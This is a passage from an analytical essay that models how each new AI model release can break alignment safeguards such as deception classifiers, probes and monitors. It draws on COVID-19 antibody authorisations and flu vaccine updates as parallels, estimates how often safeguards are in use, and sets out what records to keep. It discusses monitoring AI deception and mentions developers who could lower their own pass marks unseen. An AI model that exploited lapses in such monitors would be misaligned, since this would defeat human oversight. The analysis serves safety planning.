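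One likely reason for the difference is that bamlanivimab had substitutes, whereas Evusheld was the only authorised drug for preventing infection. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA yanks Evusheld’s authorization* reports that the FDA had said in November 2022 that Evusheld would not work against BQ.1. By the end of that month, BQ.1 and BQ.1.1 together caused more than half of US cases (FDA, 2022). With a limit of 50%, Evusheld would therefore have lost its authorisation about two months earlier. Laboratory results also cast doubt on sotrovimab in February, before it lost its authorisation, according to BioSpace's *FDA Fully Revokes Authorization of GSK and Vir’s Sotrovimab for COVID-19*. The table therefore somewhat overstates how long the products worked.

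The formal revocation dates overstate the treatments' useful life far more. After stopping their use, the FDA left most of the authorisations open so that hospitals could keep their stock in case later variants were susceptible again. For the last four products, resistant variants persisted, the stock expired, and the agency revoked the authorisations on 13 December 2024, according to the FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of a Drug Product During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025). The median would be 35 months instead of 11 if measured to revocation. A forecaster could make the same mistake by counting an alignment technique as deployed for as long as it appears in a developer's safety policy.

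### Variants as generations

For these drugs, G is the time between variants, q is the chance that a new variant defeats a given product, and R is the time needed to get a working product authorised against that variant.

The six losses fell on five dates, which were 5.3 months apart on average. Most products lasted longer than that because each variant made only some of them ineffective. Adding up the products still in use just before each date gives 13 chances for a loss. Six of these were losses, so q is about 46%. Dividing q by the average gap, G, gives a fall-back rate of 0.087 a month, or one loss per product every 11 to 12 months.

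This count leaves out variants that did not defeat a treatment, such as BA.5, which drove US cases earlier in 2022 (Reuters, 2022) without ending the authorisation of either bebtelovimab or Evusheld. Including BA.5 lowers q to 40% but also shortens G to about 4.3 months, so the fall-back rate barely changes. As with model releases, q and G have to come from the same count.

The lifetimes were also less spread out than random fall-backs would produce, with a coefficient of variation of 0.3 instead of 1. Six products are too few to be sure of this pattern, but a plausible reason for it is that the FDA was unlikely to authorise an antibody that a common variant already resisted. A new product therefore usually had some months before a resistant variant spread. Alignment techniques lack this protection when they are validated just before a model release.

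### Measuring antibody levels instead of counting infections

A conventional trial of a preventive antibody gives some people the antibody and others a placebo, then waits for infections. By the time enough people have fallen ill, the virus may have changed. Adintrevimab, an antibody from the company now called Invivyd, protected people in such a trial. But according to the drug bulletin The Medical Letter, it did not work against the Omicron variants that followed. In effect, it returned to an earlier stage of development before it was deployed.

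Invivyd re-engineered it into pemivibart, which people with weakened immune systems take to prevent COVID-19. The FDA authorised pemivibart in March 2024 without requiring a full efficacy trial. It relied on immunobridging, which predicts protection by comparing antibody levels with those that protected people in earlier trials. The method has three steps:

- A laboratory measures the concentration of antibody that neutralises half of the virus in a cell culture. For JN.1, the main variant at the time, this was 74.6 billionths of a gram per millilitre.
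- Researchers give people the drug and measure its concentration in their blood. Dividing this by the laboratory figure gives the titre, which is roughly how far the blood could be diluted and still neutralise half of the virus.
- They compare the titre with one that went with protection in an earlier trial, in this case the trial of adintrevimab.

The main comparison used titres from 28 days after the dose, whereas the same study counted infections for six months. Damaging variants appeared about five months apart, so waiting for the six-month infection count instead of using the 28-day titres could mean that the result no longer applied when it arrived.

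However, pemivibart missed its target. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Healthcare Providers* explains that the lower end of the 90% interval for the ratio of the new titre to the old one had to be above 0.8. The ratio was 0.70, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.72. The two titres also came from different laboratory methods, and using one method for both lowered the ratio to 0.35. The FDA authorised the drug after a supplementary analysis found its titres consistent with those that had protected people in trials of three other antibodies.

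Later evidence supported the decision. In a placebo-controlled part of the study, 1.9% of people given pemivibart had symptomatic COVID-19 over six months, compared with 11.9% of those given a placebo, a reduction of 84% (95% interval 61% to 94%). The FDA had authorised the drug for people with seriously weakened immune systems, which these participants did not have, but the prediction from antibody levels had been broadly right.

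### Checking each new variant

Once a drug is in use, checking it against another variant takes even less work. The same blood concentrations apply, so only the laboratory figure has to be measured again.

In August 2024, early results from other laboratories suggested that the variant KP.3.1.1 might escape pemivibart. MedPage Today's *FDA Could Soon Limit Use of Only Drug for COVID Prevention* (2024) reported that the FDA warned of this on 26 August and limited the drug's use to times when resistant variants made up no more than 90% of circulating virus. One month later, an FDA memo concluded that pemivibart probably still worked against KP.3.1.1, although neutralising that variant took 3.2 times as much antibody as neutralising JN.1.

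R was therefore about a month, if counted from the warning. Doctors could keep using the drug in the meantime, although KP.3.1.1 caused more than half of US infections by mid-September. This is like leaving a monitor on while its test results are out of date.

The FDA relied mainly on one commercial laboratory's test, even though other laboratories had reported worse results with similar antibodies. It wanted to compare every variant by the method it had used for the original authorisation. Comparing each variant with JN.1, rather than with the previous variant, also prevents a series of small losses of susceptibility from passing unnoticed.

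By February 2025, the fact sheet for pemivibart listed 15 relatives of JN.1, none of which required more than 3.9 times as much antibody as JN.1. This is reassuring, but it doesn't guarantee that the drug will keep working. Three participants in the trial had viruses with a mutation where pemivibart attaches. One such mutation raised the amount needed 22-fold, and the drug had no measurable effect in tests against another.

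Pemivibart has been authorised for more than 32 months, about three times the median for the earlier products. Before that, the United States had no authorised antibody for preventing COVID-19 for almost 14 months. One has been available for about 77% of the time since Evusheld's authorisation in December 2021. The shorter test ended the gap, but it does not explain all of the coverage since. Pemivibart lasted because later variants stayed susceptible to it, and no test could have made Evusheld work again.

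According to Invivyd (2026), the current authorisation will end on 29 June 2027 because the government is ending the underlying emergency declaration, not because of a variant. The company wants to use antibody levels to win accelerated approval for a successor. In November, Invivyd (2026) announced that antibody levels in a large trial predicted 70% to 90% protection. It has kept the data on actual infections blinded, and analysts quoted in BioSpace's *Invivyd plans FDA run for COVID-19 preventative* noted that the figure is still a projection.

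### A yearly calendar for influenza

Seasonal influenza vaccines also become outdated as the virus changes, so manufacturers update them on a fixed schedule. The World Health Organization recommends strains for the northern winter each February, and manufacturers need roughly six months to produce the vaccine before vaccination starts in autumn. Regulators don't ask for a new efficacy trial each time the strains in an established vaccine change, because the manufacturing process stays the same.

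In the model's terms, G is a year and R is about half a year, but most of the work on a flu vaccine happens before the season when people need it. The drawback is that experts have to choose the strains months ahead. In the 2014–15 season, the main circulating strain had drifted from the one in the vaccine, so the vaccine protected people poorly.

An alignment team could treat its recipe for retraining the deception classifier the same way. It would validate the recipe thoroughly once, then check on each new model only that the recipe had produced a classifier of the usual quality.

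Updates still depend on demand and on a developer willing to make them. When Janssen gave up its COVID-19 vaccine in 2023, it told the FDA that there was no demand for new lots and that it did not intend to adapt the vaccine to new variants. A safeguard that earns its developer nothing could lapse in the same way, even if testing an update took little time.

### Limits of the medical parallel

A drug maker can't delay a new variant until its product is ready or get a copy of the variant a month early. An AI developer can do both with a new model, so it has ways of protecting coverage that antibody makers never had. But a developer can also switch all its users to a new model in a day. Even XBB.1.5, which spread quickly, took four weeks to go from 7% to 43% of US cases, according to The Medical Letter (2023).

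Testing is much easier in medicine. A laboratory can measure within days whether an antibody neutralises a new variant, and the virus behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. The result helps predict protection because earlier trials had linked antibody levels to infections. In alignment research, nobody has shown that a classifier with a given score on staged lies prevents a given share of harmful deception in real use. Showing this would take several full validations that count real failures. Until then, a team could run a short test but wouldn't know how much protection a pass implies.

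In medicine, companies make the drugs, a separate agency tracks the variants, and the FDA decides whether the evidence is good enough. An AI developer usually releases the model, chooses the test and judges the result itself. The FDA published both the target and the result when it accepted pemivibart despite the missed target, so outsiders could question the decision, whereas an AI developer that lowered its own pass mark to meet a release date might not have to tell anyone.

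## Calculation: estimates with observed values put in

A full estimate for the deception classifier needs one assumption about what a new model destroys. Suppose the early work, from the idea to the small-model demonstration, takes exactly nine months and survives every release. Only the last three months are at risk. They consist of the four-step validation used earlier, with about three weeks per step on average, and a fall-back sends the team back to the first step. The developer switches the classifier on as soon as it passes. With random fall-backs at a rate of λ = q/G, the formulas from the theory sections become

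expected total = 9 + ((1 + 0.75λ)^4 − 1)/λ

coverage = 1/(1 + 0.75λ)^4

Recent gaps between a developer's top models were 40 to 77 days, so G = 2 months is a fair central value. One month is close to Anthropic's pace if we count releases from every model line, and six months suits a technique that only occasional releases can affect. For q, 0.25 is typical of the range for training methods, 0.5 is plausible for a probe with a strict false-alarm limit, and 1 applies when the new network's internal size changes.

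### What an estimate looks like

The deadline columns give the exact chance that the classifier deploys in the 3 or 15 months left after the early work. During validation, the next event is always either the end of a step or a fall-back, and the classifier deploys once four steps in a row end without a fall-back.

| G (months) | q | Expected total (months) | Deployed within 12 months | Deployed within 24 months | Coverage |
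|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall-backs | 0 | 12.0 | 57% | over 99% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 12.1 | 54% | over 99% | 88% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 52% | over 99% | 78% |
| 6 | 1 | 12.6 | 48% | over 99% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 12.4 | 50% | over 99% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 45% | over 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 14.1 | 36% | 97% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 13.0 | 45% | over 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 36% | 97% | 28% |
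| 1 | 1 | 17.4 | 24% | 85% | 11% |

Some rows are identical because only the ratio of q to G matters when fall-backs are random.

In the central case (G = 2, q = 0.5), fall-backs add one month to the forward-only estimate of 12 months. A forecaster who cared only about the date of first deployment could almost ignore them, but the classifier is then in use only half the time.

The table assumes that the technique eventually passes every stage. If each of the four stages has an 80% chance of success, the table's probabilities must be multiplied by 0.41. The chance of meeting a 12-month deadline then falls from 45% to 18%, and the chance of meeting a 24-month deadline falls from over 99% to 41%. For most rows, the risk that the technique doesn't work at all lowers the two-year forecast much more than new models do.

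Wang and Lu's exponential approximation is a quicker way to calculate the deadline columns, and for work made of equal phases its accuracy improves very quickly as phases are added. In the bottom row, it gives 83% within 24 months, close to the exact 85%. For the 12-month deadline, it gives 30% instead of 24% because it ignores the time the four steps take even when they all go well.

Three further assumptions affect the coverage column:

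- The table charges three months for every repeat. Two weeks to two months seemed more reasonable for a team with its tests ready. If repeats take one month, coverage rises from 50% to 78% in the central case and from 11% to 41% in the bottom row.
- Real releases are more regular than random ones. With releases exactly a month apart, coverage at q = 1 is 1% instead of 11%. At q = 0.25 it is 46% instead of 50%, because harmless releases in between make the gaps between fall-backs irregular anyway.
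- If the team has to repeat all the tests to find out whether a release left the validation intact, the central case has the coverage of q = 1, which is 28%.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time from the central case, which has an expected total of 13.0 months and coverage of 50%. The ranges for G and q roughly follow the evidence. The range for R runs from the shortest plausible revalidation time to six months, twice the value assumed so far.

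| Input | Range | Expected total (months) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation length G | 77 days to 40 days | 12.7 to 13.5 | 58% to 37% |
| Invalidation probability q | 0.1 to 1 | 12.2 to 14.1 | 86% to 28% |
| Validation time R | two weeks to six months | 9.5 to 19.3 | 88% to 28% |
| Carry-over | lose one step to lose everything | 12.5 to 71 | 81% to 5% |

Carry-over affects both answers most. If each fall-back also destroys the nine months of early work, the expected total rises from about one year to about six (or to 39 months, with 9% coverage, if the early work consists of three stages of varying length). Total loss at every release is unlikely for a probe. When Duan retrained probes on updated models, they regained a median of 98% of the accuracy they had lost, so the signal was usually still there. But OpenAI's monitoring of its long-running model had to go back at least to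 proof of principle. If one fall-back in ten destroys the early work and the other nine lose only the validation, the expected total is 15 months and coverage is 40%, so even rare deep setbacks add more delay than doubling q does.

Much of R's apparently large effect on the total comes from the time the work itself takes. Without any fall-backs, the totals would be 9.5 and 15 months. Fall-backs add almost nothing to the first total and 4.3 months to the second.

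Coverage depends on R, q and G only through qR/G, so doubling R, doubling q or halving G would each reduce it from 50% to 28%. G changes the answer least in the table because developers publish their release dates, which keeps its range narrow. A forecaster with limited time would therefore do better to refine q, R and above all the estimate of what survives a release, since more precise release dates would barely change the result.

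### A choice between two techniques

Suppose a developer releases a model every month on average and can maintain only one of two monitors. The quick monitor takes three months to validate, but every release breaks it. The durable monitor takes six months, and one release in four breaks it. Validation has four equal steps for each monitor, and the early work on both is done.

| | Quick monitor | Durable monitor |
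|---|---|---|
| Fall-back rate λ (per month) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Expected wait for first deployment | 8.4 months | 10.3 months |
| Average time in use before a fall-back | 1 month | 4 months |
| Coverage | 11% | 28% |
| Expected time in use over the first two years | 2.4 months | 5.5 months |

A stage-gate estimate would rank the quick monitor first and overstate its lead as three months instead of two. But the durable monitor gives more than twice as much protection over two years, because each success lasts four times as long.

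The quick monitor's lead is also short. The chance that a monitor is in use on a given date equals its long-run coverage multiplied by a factor that starts at zero and approaches one. This chance is higher for the quick monitor for a little over three months, and higher for the durable one after that. By about month five, the durable monitor has caught up in total expected protection, although the average time to first deployment is longer than that for both monitors. The quick monitor is the better choice only if the developer needs protection within the next few months, for instance for an imminent risky training run.

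With releases exactly a month apart, the quick monitor loses even that advantage. Its expected wait becomes 21 months and its coverage 1%, while the durable monitor's wait rises only to 11 months and its coverage falls only to 24%. Observed schedules are closer to regular than to random, so the durable monitor probably has both the shorter wait and the higher coverage at this pace.

The result depends on how often the developer releases models. If releases come at random, every six months on average, the wait is 3.6 months for the quick monitor and 6.6 months for the durable one, with coverage of 62% and 78% respectively. A developer that releases this slowly might reasonably prefer the quick monitor because it would be working three months earlier.

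### Fall-backs that cluster

One objection is that fall-backs don't arrive at a steady rate. A developer may release several similar models on which most techniques still work, then change its training method and break many of those techniques within a few months.

Suppose calm periods with a fall-back every 20 months alternate with turbulent periods with one every 2.2 months. If each kind takes up half the time and lasts much longer than a validation, the average is still one fall-back every four months, as in the central case. The expected total stays at about 13 months. Average coverage rises from 50% to 59%, because calm periods raise it more than the extra fall-backs in turbulent periods lower it.

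Coverage is 86% in calm periods but only 31% in turbulent ones. The average doesn't show this gap, which matters for safety because a model is most likely to misbehave in new ways when its training method changes. The objection barely weakens the forecast of first deployment, but forecasters should report coverage separately for the periods after large changes.

Averages are even less informative if the periods never alternate. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* proves that, under suitable conditions, the long-run share of time spent on useful work converges even when failure rates vary and tasks depend on each other. It also gives an exception, in which one of two failure rates is chosen at random at the start and never changes. The share can then be zero under one rate and positive under the other, so an average over both describes neither case. For the same reason, two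 developers with very different training habits need separate estimates.

### Techniques that fail together

The calculation follows one technique, but developers rely on several, and having several helps less if the same release breaks them all. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much the weaknesses of seven alignment techniques overlap by comparing them against seven general conditions that could make them fail. RLHF, its variant that uses AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. One of these, an extreme or sudden gain in capability, is especially likely to arrive with a new model. Dung and Mai judge that it could also make AI debate fail, in which two systems argue in front of a human judge.

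Dung and Mai judge that representation engineering, which reads and edits a model's internal activity, would withstand such a jump. The probe experiments are a reason for some caution, since even modest fine-tuning can break a tool that reads internal activity. Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They identify techniques that might fail for the same reason but give no probabilities.

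The fall-back model can supply some. Take three techniques like the classifier in the central case, each with its own team and coverage of 50%. The chance that at least one is in use at a given time is

- 88% if their fall-backs are independent;
- 64% if every fall-back breaks all three, but the teams' repair times are independent;
- 50% if every fall-back breaks all three and the repairs take equally long, for example because all three teams are waiting for the same access or the same reviewer.

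Separate teams thus recover some protection even when the techniques break together, because the gap ends when the first team finishes its repair. To get near 88%, though, a developer needs techniques that different kinds of change would break. If each technique covers a different risk, "at least one in use" is too low a standard. The developer then needs all of them working at once, and shared failures do less harm than independent ones.

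### Guesses about q

The most serious objection is that nobody has measured q for frontier models, and an expert's guess may be little better than none. A bad guess is tolerable when estimating the expected total, provided that the early work survives, because raising q from 0.1 to 1 in the sensitivity table changes the total by only two months. But over the same range of q, coverage falls from 86% to 28%, which is too wide a spread to settle most decisions. In that case, a forecaster should publish the range and say which value of q would change the decision.

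Experience with a single technique narrows the range very slowly. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, but the 95% interval still allows a failure rate of up to 8.8%. By the same calculation, a technique that has survived all six releases in a year could have a q as high as 46%. Bringing the upper limit below 10% would require surviving 36 releases in a row, which takes six years at two-month intervals. The developer would probably have changed its training methods several times by then.

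Pooling records from many techniques is faster, and some evidence suggests it works. Duan tested whether the damage to a probe could be predicted before anyone ran it on the updated model. Simple averages of past cases, grouped by features such as the kind of update and what the probe detects, had a rank correlation of about 0.6 with the actual damage. A trained predictor reached 0.72 on kinds of update that were not in its training data, compared with 0.58 for the best set of averages. Its advantage nearly disappeared on a model that was not in its training data. The study covered only two small models, so these correlations may not hold for frontier systems, but they do suggest that a table of past results would be a better starting point than intuition.

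### What to record

Such a table needs an entry for every technique at every release, including the releases at which nothing happened. Each entry should contain

- the exact model and its settings, and whether it shares a base model with its predecessor;
- the technique's stage before and after the release, with the date of every move, including moves backward and repeats of the same stage;
- the reason for any move backward and, if a new test prompted it, that test's result on the old model;
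- the dates on which the team got access, started revalidation and finished it, with unfinished repairs left open;
- the version of the tests, and which earlier data, code and results the team reused.

Details about the model help avoid counting false survivals. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If an estimator counts them as two releases, a classifier that works on both is wrongly recorded as having survived a model change. Settings can also change behaviour. 新智元 reports that the default reasoning effort fell from high to medium between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that Anthropic advised customers to rerun their tests of that setting instead of copying the old one.

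Test versions matter because tests become too easy as models improve. 新智元 gives the example of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark on which the leading model scored 0.37% in March 2026 and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. If a safety test becomes too easy that quickly, a technique may seem to survive a release only because the test can no longer reveal a failure.

With these entries, q is the number of fall-backs divided by the number of times a validated technique was exposed to a new release. The fall-back rate is the number of fall-backs divided by the number of months techniques spent validated. Partly finished validations need their own count, since a release may undo them more or less often than finished ones.

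The estimate of R has to include unfinished repairs. Suppose four finished repairs took eight months in total, and two others are still open after five months each. The finished repairs average two months. Dividing all 18 months of repair work by the four completions gives 4.5 months, which is the better estimate of R if the chance of finishing is roughly constant. In the central case, coverage is 62% if R is two months and 37% if R is 4.5 months.

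Ten techniques followed through six releases would produce 60 entries in a year. If 15 were fall-backs, q would be 25%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 38% if the entries were independent. But the entries probably wouldn't be independent. If one release caused ten of the 15 fall-backs, the estimate would mostly reflect that release, and the true uncertainty would be much greater. The record should therefore group fall-backs by release, which also makes it possible to measure how often techniques fail together.
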